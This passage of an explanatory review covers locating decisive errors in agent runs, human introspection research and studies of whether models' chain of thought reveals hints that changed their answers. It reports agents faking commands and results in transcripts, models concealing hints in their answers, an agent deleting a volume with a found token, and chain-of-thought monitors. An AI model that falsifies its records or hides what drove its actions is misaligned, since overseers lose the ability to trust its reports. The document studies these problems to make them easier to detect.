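The seven models date from 2025, and the 21 combinations passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks. Agents have improved since then. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single attempt succeeded 81.8% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the step timings may be different for current agents. But hidden failure also occurs outside the runs that Zhao's team studied. Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 runs from a wider range of work, and 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that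 looked correct by itself.

They also found that about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, because the failure built up gradually. Zhao's team marked a decisive error in every failed run. The two groups used different definitions, but some of the errors Zhao's team marked may be the annotators' best choice among several candidates.

### Finding the decisive error

A developer who wants to know why a run failed often has only the log and a wrong result. Reading hundreds of steps takes a long time, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the responsible step. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs by agents, many of them working in teams. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. According to *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), models in the original tests found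 fewer than 15% of these steps.

Recent models do little better when they read the whole log and answer. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them and found accuracy between 14.7% and 17.9%. Its own method has the model link each step to the earlier steps whose results it used, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. This raised accuracy to between 48.9% and 52.7%.

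In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out of the comparison, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The method found the decisive error, at step 16, by following the connections between the three steps.

The best results on Who&When and three later benchmarks differ widely:

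| Benchmark | Origin of the errors | Average steps per run | Best rate of finding the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Ordinary failures | 22 | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | Planted by researchers | 7.5 | 80.3%, on 300 of its text runs |
| TRAVERSE, software tasks | Ordinary failures | 28 | 26.8%, general-purpose models only |
| TRAVERSE, terminal tasks | Ordinary failures | 33 | 32.3%, general-purpose models only |
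| LongRCA Bench | Ordinary failures | 156 | 24.1% |

The task in TRAVERSE, a benchmark that Rahman's team built from its runs, is to find the first mistake in a run, whether or not that mistake was decisive. The team also trained a small model to do this, and it did better than the much larger general-purpose models.

The high score on Who&When Pro needs caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. This gives good evidence of what caused each failure, but the runs are short and the planted errors can be easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that looks at one step at a time, so it cannot compare a step with earlier ones. It still found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's agent systems. In one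 of those systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the error. Models trained on these runs learned to rely on this clue, and their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. The scores of models without such training fell by at most 9 points. Deng's team obtained the 80.3% score without training on the benchmark, so the clue probably doesn't account for it.

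People have trouble finding the decisive step as well. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), computer science students annotated long failed runs. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but a model's answer that is marked wrong may sometimes be one that a careful person would also have given. Whether a step is decisive depends on whether the run would have succeeded if that step had been different, and a reader of the log has to imagine the rest of that run. An investigator who can replay the run can correct the step and see what happens.

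Checking whether a report matches the log seems much easier than finding out why a run failed. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that found 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample. The researchers had also marked 91% of the claims it flagged. When they simply asked the same model to look for such claims, it found 60%. A company could run a detector like this on every report before a developer reads it, but might still not know why a given run failed.

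### Actions and reasons

A complete log shows what an agent did and when, but many logs are incomplete. More than a third of the candidate breakdowns that Tang's team discarded were claims that an agent had not done something that it might have done outside the recorded chat. Agents can also interfere with the record. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked commands or results in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from one hacking incident, according to Smyth and colleagues. Investigators therefore need logs from software that the agent cannot alter.

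Even a complete and genuine log does not establish why the model chose an action. The log of the website run shows that the agent ran a search, received no output and wrote its pages in `/app`. It also contains the agent's reasoning text, but that text, like any chain of thought, may leave out something that affected the next command.

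## Psychological studies: how people explain errors and judge explanations

If a log does not show why a person did something, investigators can ask her. When the billing programmer says she assumed the database stored local time, her colleagues will probably believe her unless they suspect her of lying. But an honest answer can also be wrong, because people do not always know why they acted as they did. Psychologists have tested this by controlling one influence on people's choices and then asking them to explain those choices.

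### Reasons people give for their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the interviewers asked about it directly.

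Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. A fine knit, for example, is a more plausible reason for liking stockings than their place at the end of the table. On this theory, people will be right whenever the true cause is also plausible, so a correct explanation does not prove that they observed their own thinking.

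They admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, and that position may have been only one of several causes. The study also can't show which shoppers would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in another order.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the one they had not chosen instead.

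Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including people who said later that they had noticed raised the figure to at most 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to detect than swaps between similar ones. So in most trials, people explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. A few people described the face they had originally picked. For example, one participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

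Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap and kept quiet out of politeness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

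According to a definition quoted in *Stranger than Fiction*, people confabulate when they answer a question without knowing the answer and without meaning to deceive anyone. An engineer could easily do this when she finds an old line of code under her own name, because she can see what the line does and think of a sensible reason for it whether or not she remembers writing it. However, a programmer who spends an afternoon on a billing program has thought much more about what she is doing than someone who chooses between two faces in seconds and has little reason to care about the result.

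### Comparing people with observers

One way to test whether people know their own reasons is to compare their reports with a stranger's guesses. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, then said how much each detail had affected each judgment. A second group never saw the file, but guessed from short descriptions how such details would affect their own judgments.

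For intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects, and the observers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For the other three judgments, the readers' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the guesses were about equally poor. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. To be more accurate than the observer, a person needs privileged access, which is information about her own states that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs lacks.

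This is a good test, but the experiment provides only weak evidence that people fail it. Each correlation compared group averages for only five details, so a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Critics later also objected to the statistical methods, and found evidence of access when they reanalysed the data.

### When a report is reliable

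Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, approached the problem by asking what a person could have remembered. In their model, people can report whatever they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. It is lost from there within seconds if their attention shifts. Some of it reaches long-term memory, but people can later retrieve only part of that, and which part depends on the question. If they never paid attention to something, they have no memory of it and can only infer an answer.

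Reports are therefore most reliable when people give them during a task or just after it, about things they attended to on that occasion. Ericsson and Simon warn against asking people to summarise how they generally work or to say what they would have done in other circumstances, because people can answer either question with a theory. They also expect people to report little about steps they have practised enough to carry out automatically.

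Ericsson and Simon argue that many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review asked for information that nobody could have remembered. For example, a shopper who saw the stockings in one order has no memory of how she would have chosen if she had seen them in another. Ericsson and Simon also blame the delay between the choice and the question, but this is less convincing because Nisbett and Wilson say they usually asked within seconds or minutes of the choice.

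Reports can be very accurate under better conditions. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people sorted cards and gave their reasons, and the reasons fitted the placements in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Specific details make a report more credible. Someone who merely agrees that she broke a problem into smaller goals may be guessing, but if she immediately names goals that fit the other evidence of how she solved it, she probably remembers them. A report is less informative about what it leaves out, because a person can attend to something and forget it before she mentions it.

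The philosophy paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection should be judged only on the process. A shopper might know that she compared four pairs of stockings and preferred the last one, but not that its position influenced her. This argument may defend introspection against the stocking study, but it doesn't much help an investigator, who wants to know the causes.

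*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people have some privileged access. In each of three studies, the researchers asked 300 people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Every option had nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of its kitchen. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

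The researchers then showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers had seen every choice, so the participants must have used information that the choices did not reveal. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the participants' correlation for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, much lower than the actual result.

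Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their overall method, compared with about 17% by chance. The conditions favoured accuracy, since the researchers listed the attributes on the screen and told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing. They did not test whether people could detect an unexpected influence, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Someone could miss such an influence even if she accurately described everything she had considered.

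### Programmers' accounts of their own errors

Programming involves both careful thought and habit. The billing programmer may have thought hard about retries and then typed `.date()` automatically. After studying Alice programmers, Ko and Myers (2004), in *A framework and methodology for studying the causes of software errors*, reviewed seven earlier classifications of programming problems and found the same three kinds of cause: knowledge, attention and strategy.

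The billing error is in ordinary code of a kind that often causes trouble. *A Framework and Methodology for Studying the Causes of Errors* (LaToza, 2017) summarises observations of four novices and lists trouble implementing expressions, such as a comparison of two dates, as a frequent cause of defects (33%).

If Ericsson and Simon are right, a programmer can report some causes of her errors better than others. She can remember a false belief if she had it in mind while she worked. She may remember that the phone rang, but not that she left out the conversion, because if she had noticed, she would have put it in. She can describe the cases her algorithm was meant to handle, but if she never thought of Tokyo, she can't remember leaving it out.

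Her sentence, "I assumed the database stored local time", could therefore describe two different things. She may have thought about the question and reached the wrong answer, perhaps because her previous project stored local times. Or she may not have thought about time zones at all, and only later used the word "assumed" to describe what the code implies. In the second case she isn't lying, but an observer could have written the same sentence after reading the code. An investigator can ask why she thought the times were local. If she names a page she read or a table she looked at, that is evidence that she did think about the question, and the investigator may be able to check it.

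Records made before the failure are better still. Ko and Myers include computer scientist Donald Knuth's classification of his own errors in writing TeX, a typesetting program. His comment on trivial typos was "my original pencil draft was correct". If the draft still exists, anyone can check this by comparing it with the program. A programmer's notes, or a message she wrote to explain a change when she made it, can serve the same purpose.

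Developers also forget code they have worked on. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger and colleagues asked 60 open-source developers how familiar they still were with files they had worked on, and compared their answers with the files' recorded history. Forgetting substantially affected familiarity, and a standard psychological forgetting curve partly fitted the results. The survey measured how well developers thought they knew the code. It didn't test whether they could explain why they wrote it, but a developer who has forgotten what a file does will probably have trouble remembering why she chose a particular expression in it.

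The problem is worse if the programmer did not write the code. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) recounts an experiment in which MIT students had to write a program in Fortran, a language they did not know. Students with a language model finished much faster, but students without one were much better at explaining the program some time later. An employee whose company asks her to answer for an agent's code may be able to say why she approved it but not how it works.

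### Hindsight and blameless postmortems

The billing programmer already knows that customers in Tokyo paid twice when someone asks her for an explanation. This knowledge may lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the bias in 1975 using descriptions of events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Readers who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it.

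Hindsight can distort both the programmer's account of her error and other people's judgment of it. She may remember a vague doubt about time zones that she never had. Her manager, who now knows which line was wrong, may think anyone would have spotted it among the hundreds of lines that worked. People who read an agent's log after a failure face the same risk when they decide which step was obviously wrong.

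Fear of punishment also affects accounts of errors, since an engineer who expects to lose her job has a reason to leave things out. Many software companies therefore hold blameless postmortems, and GitLab's decision to redact engineers' names in future was a similar measure. John Allspaw explained the method in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), when he worked at the online marketplace Etsy. Engineers describe, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they expected and assumed. Allspaw argued that a company that punishes people for errors will not learn how they happened.

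These questions resemble the ones Ericsson and Simon recommend because they ask for memories of a particular occasion. "What did you expect this check to do for a customer who had just paid?" asks about something the programmer probably thought about. "Why didn't you convert the time zone?" asks her to explain why she didn't think of something, and reveals what the investigator considers the right answer. Investigators can also use logs to reconstruct events before they interview anyone. A command or an open file may remind an engineer what she was doing, and the log may reveal mistakes in her memory.

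The method gives people less reason to hide things, but it can't recover a memory that never formed. It works partly because investigators don't have to depend on one person's memory. Ko and Myers adapt Reason's idea that a failure usually passes through several layers of defence, each of which may contain a long-dormant error. Their layers are the specification, the programmer, the programming tools and the program. In the billing case, an investigator needs the programmer's account for only one of these layers. She can read the specification to see whether it mentions time zones, and she can test whether the programming tools give any warning.

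Investigators should give most weight to what the programmer wrote down before the failure. They can usually rely on a specific account, given soon after the failure, of what she read, believed and intended, particularly if the file history supports it. They should treat her explanation of why her attention lapsed, and any claim about what she would have done if she had known more, as hypotheses. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be fair to demand more than this of a model.

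### How readers use explanations

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps the reader do something, such as fix a bug or reject a wrong answer, and readers may like explanations that don't help. *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 103 people, who each had up to three attempts to repair one short Python program. One group saw Python's standard error message. The others saw a small language model's rewrite of it, either as brief practical advice or as a longer explanation of the likely cause.

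Participants rated the brief version as clearer and less demanding than the standard message. They also rated the longer version better in several respects, although the more skilled participants found it wordy. But neither version produced a statistically significant improvement in debugging:

| | Standard message | Brief rewrite | Longer rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled participants who fixed the bug | 46% | 54% | 42% |
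| More skilled participants who fixed the bug | 68% | 82% | 90% |

The rewritten messages may still have helped. Across both skill levels, 60% of people fixed the bug with the standard message and 71% with the brief rewrite. With only 35 people in each of these groups, the true effect could be anything from about 11 percentage points worse to about 33 points better. Moraru and colleagues also cite a large randomised study suggesting that GPT-written messages can reduce the number of extra attempts programmers need. Their own result still shows that high ratings are poor evidence of a practical benefit.

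In that experiment, the model was explaining someone else's bug. Explanations are harder to judge when a model explains its own answer, because the answer may be wrong and the explanation may make it more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) studied people who answered law-school admission questions and judged the tone of reviews with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw the recommendations alone.

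An effect like this can be hard to notice when a model is usually right. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a reader accepts 70% of its answers without explanations and 85% with them. If the explanations are equally persuasive for right and wrong answers, she accepts 68 right answers instead of 56, but also 17 wrong ones instead of 14. She may feel that the explanations help, and on most questions they do, but she now catches only three of the 20 errors instead of six.

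*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. The model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether they were correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give a reader something to check.

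Showing people how a model really works does not necessarily help them catch its errors either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 participants across a series of experiments estimate apartment prices using a simple statistical model. Some participants could see exactly how the model calculated each price, so the explanation was faithful by design. They were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes than participants who saw only its predictions, apparently because they had too much information.

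## Experiments on what models say about their own reasoning

Researchers can ask a language model the same question again, with the options in a different order and no memory of its first answer, and compare any change in its output with the reasons it gives. Nisbett and Wilson could not do this with the shoppers they asked to choose among stockings.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these features changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25%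 of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

Young repeated the test in early 2026 on twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model first answered, without a hint, 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, Young picked one of the three wrong options at random as the target. The model then answered the question six more times, each with a different hint pointing to the target. Young told the model in one hint that a Stanford professor believed the target was correct, and in another that the model had given that answer in an earlier conversation. Of the other four hints, one placed the target in the question's metadata, one described it as the answer the automatic grader expected, one attributed it to unauthorised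 access to the answer key, and one moved it to the top of the list of options without adding any text.

A case counts as influenced if the model gave some other answer without the hint and switched to the target with it. Young examined only these cases, because a model that ignores a hint has no influence to report:

faithfulness rate = (influenced cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced cases)

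The five hints that added text produced 10,276 influenced cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key most often (79.4%) and their own supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%).

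The lowest figure may be partly an artefact of chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, and that removing a comma can change its answer. Young ran each question only once with each hint, so some models will have switched to the target by chance, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge. When the hint was moving the target to the top of the list, models switched in only 186 runs, about 3%, and that number includes any chance switches. If chance produced 186 switches with every hint, the acknowledgement rate for the other 464 of the 650 cases involving an earlier answer could be as high as 50%. The figure for the stolen answer key would change little, because it rests on 3,232 cases.

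All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, their reasoning text will be more informative about errors than about correct answers reached by a shortcut.

An engineer could run a similar test on the billing program. She would add an old file containing the faulty date comparison to the project, then check whether the agent writes the bug more often with the file there and whether it mentions the file. The published rates come from multiple-choice questions, so they do not predict what she would find.

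### Reasoning text and final answers

Users often read a model's answer but skip its chain of thought, or see only a summary of it. Young searched both the chains of thought and the answers for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, such words appeared in 93.0% of the chains of thought but in none of the answers.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gives the full breakdown for all twelve models, using a slightly different set of 10,506 influenced cases:

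| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning text does not mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would find the hint mentioned in about a third of cases, compared with about 88% for someone who read the reasoning text. The gap varied greatly between models. Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 94.7% of cases, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The gap also varied with the hint. Models often repeated the professor's opinion in their answers, but in 62.7% of cases with the stolen answer key, they mentioned the key only in their reasoning.

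This method probably exaggerates the gap. The search words include "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can easily appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with the hint, and reasoning text is usually much longer than the answer. The zero for GPT-OSS-120B is also weaker evidence of concealment than it seems. If 819 answers contained none of these common words, most of them were probably very short, and an answer that is little more than a letter leaves out all reasons, not only the hint.

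In *Lie to Me*, Young writes that models "systematically suppress" their acknowledgement of hints. The companion paper suggests instead that the gap is a by-product of training, because rewards that depend only on the final answer don't encourage a model to explain itself in that answer. The keyword counts can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a team that keeps a coding agent's final report but discards its reasoning text may lose the only written sign of what influenced the code.

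### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The measured faithfulness rate also depends on who or what judges the reasoning text. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A set of 38 search patterns found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of them, though the paper's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%, so the 74.4% may be wrong. A combined method used the patterns first, then sent the cases they missed to a panel of three language models, and found an acknowledgement in 82.6%. The third method, which used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, found one in 69.7%.

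The methods differ mainly in how they treat a hint that the model mentions but does not appear to rely on. Suppose a model notes that a professor favours option B, then uses chemistry to argue for B. A search pattern will match the word "professor" and count the case as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the written reasoning depended on the professor's opinion, might not. With the professor hint, the combined method counted 97.3% of cases as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. There were 883 cases that only the combined method counted as faithful, and two that only Claude Sonnet 4 did.

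The choice of method also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the combined method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth and third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8% under the two methods. Both scores are far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported, but Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have been updated since.

Added together, the published counts show that the combined method and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed that the model acknowledged the hint in 62.7% of cases and that it did not in 10.4%. They disagreed about the other 26.9%. Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so the study can't show which method was right more often.

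The stricter standard is more useful for someone investigating an error. In these cases the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint probably mattered. Reasoning text that mentions the professor in passing but attributes the answer to the chemistry is misleading about what decided it. The billing programmer would mislead in the same way if she admitted that her phone had rung but insisted that it made no difference.

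### Whether an omission makes reasoning text unfaithful

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against assuming that a chain of thought shows how a model reached its answer. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

A reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), argues that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that a chain of thought is unfaithful. The 2025 version criticizes hint tests for assuming that a network's computation can be written out neatly as a series of steps. If it can't, every chain of thought will leave something out, which is not the same as reporting something false. When models could write more, they mentioned hints up to 90% of the time in some settings.

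The reply also found that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning text without appearing in it. For example, an old file in the project might lead the billing agent to write "charge times are already local", which might then lead it to write `.date()`. The sentence would be a cause of the bug even though it doesn't mention the file. An engineer who read it would learn what the agent had got wrong but not where the false idea came from, and the old file would still be there to mislead the next run.

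*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that a model may leave out a hint simply because mentioning it doesn't help the model reach an answer. If training rewards correct answers, it will encourage a model to write down intermediate results that it needs later, such as a step in a long calculation, but it won't give the model the same reason to mention that a professor influenced the answer.

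Reasoning text can be wrong as well as incomplete. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and separately "Is Y bigger than X?", without planting a hint. Models sometimes said yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time, though at least one of the arguments had to be wrong. The pattern suggests that the model was inclined to say yes and then argued for that answer.

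### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

If models write down what they need, their reasoning text should be more complete when a task is too hard to do without it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this. METR wrote 131 clues for maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues stated the answer plainly, and others were puzzles that a model could solve only by writing out the steps.

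Under METR's relaxed standard, reasoning text counted as faithful if it mentioned the clue or contained every major step in working it out. A model that showed the calculation could pass even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, the researchers found only three in which the text plausibly failed this standard. Models often failed, even with complex clues, when the standard required them to say that they had used the clue.

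The researchers also had another model read the question, the reasoning text and the answer, and judge whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without one. Despite this accuracy, such a monitor could still raise many false alarms if clue use were rare. Among 10,000 runs, 100 of which used a clue, it would flag about 99 of those and 376 of the others, so only about one flag in five would be correct. METR needed an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them otherwise.

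The result is more reassuring about long plans than about small choices. The agent at PocketOS had to find a token and work out a request that would delete a volume, a task where a model benefits from writing down its reasoning. The billing agent only had to choose `date` over `astimezone`, which it could do in a single step. METR's monitor did well even with simple clues, but it could check for a suspicious jump to the answer of a hard problem, and an ordinary bug may leave no such sign.

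*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) studied the effect of difficulty by editing the model's reasoning text. Jia and Mu took correct answers from Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, and altered one step of the reasoning, for instance by changing a number. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. If it still reached the correct answer, the altered text had not determined the result.

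On school maths, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations. The rate was 22.3% on the general knowledge questions in MMLU and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. The model's normal accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% and 57.9%. Jia and Mu had altered the maths steps differently from those in the other tasks, so they compared tasks using the same kind of alteration. Changed numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time in difficult arithmetic, about 16 times as often as in school maths.

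The pattern was similar in a second small model. A third, trained for reasoning, followed fewer of the altered steps. Jia and Mu conclude that monitoring reasoning text reveals little on easy tasks, because the text largely doesn't affect the model's answer. Results from METR's monitor suggest that this is too pessimistic, since text can reveal something about a run even if it didn't cause the answer.

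Neither study shows whether the text describes what the network computed. Jia and Mu tested only whether changing the text changes the answer. A model might follow its written steps and still have produced them for reasons it never wrote down. Researchers can test more directly whether the text matches the computation by measuring activations, for example to compare how a network adds two numbers with how the model says it added them.

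### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps a reader predict what a model will do next, instead of looking for omissions. If the billing agent says it assumed that stored times were local, a reader will expect it to convert them when told in the request that they are in UTC. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this with yes-or-no decisions. A model read a short profile, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and symptoms, decided whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. Another model, the predictor, then read a profile that differed in one or two details and guessed what the first model would decide. It made one guess without the explanation and one with it. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain,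 is:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The explanations have removed 30% of the predictor's errors. Dividing by the error rate without explanations makes it easier to compare results that start from different accuracies. A rise from 90% to 93%, for example, also removes 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

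The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. They averaged the results from five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

These are averages, and some explanations were highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as all five predictors guessing wrongly after reading the explanation. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, and the smallest models had the highest rates. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted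 that it would carry on again.

The gain also depended heavily on the subject, averaging 42.8% on decisions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas like this one. Misleading explanations did not usually seem to hide social bias, though. When the task was to predict people's incomes, models' explanations were more likely to be misleading when education or occupation changed than when race or sex did. Models seem to have had the most difficulty describing how they used some of the details relevant to the task.

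Helpful explanations do not by themselves show that a model has privileged access to its own states. As Nisbett and Wilson did with people, Mayne and colleagues made a comparison with outsiders. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and measured the gain again:

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
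|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' explanations of themselves were better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning text, which a model can read when it explains itself. But the Gemma models had an advantage too, and they do not write such text before answering. This is good evidence of some privileged access, though the effect is small, since another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain.

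Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining error. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with the actual 35.6%. Mayne and colleagues also varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first. This complicates the results, because an explanation given first can influence the answer as well as describe it.

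The main advantage of this method is that it works on ordinary decisions. Mayne and colleagues expect hint tests to become less informative as models stop following hints, and they quote Anthropic, which admitted in 2025 that it had no viable test of faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models still follow some wrong hints, but a hint test can examine only the cases in which they do, while a prediction test can include every decision. Nobody has yet extended this prediction test from yes-or-no decisions to longer outputs such as code.

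### Asking what would have changed the answer

An investigator could also ask the model what would have changed its answer. Ericsson and Simon warned against asking people such questions. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) that models answer them badly too.

The researchers used simplified versions of real datasets in which they could list every possible case. In one, a model had to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers collected the model's predictions for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter each case so that its prediction would be reversed. They called the altered case valid if the model gave the opposite answer in a fresh session, and minimal if no smaller change would have worked.

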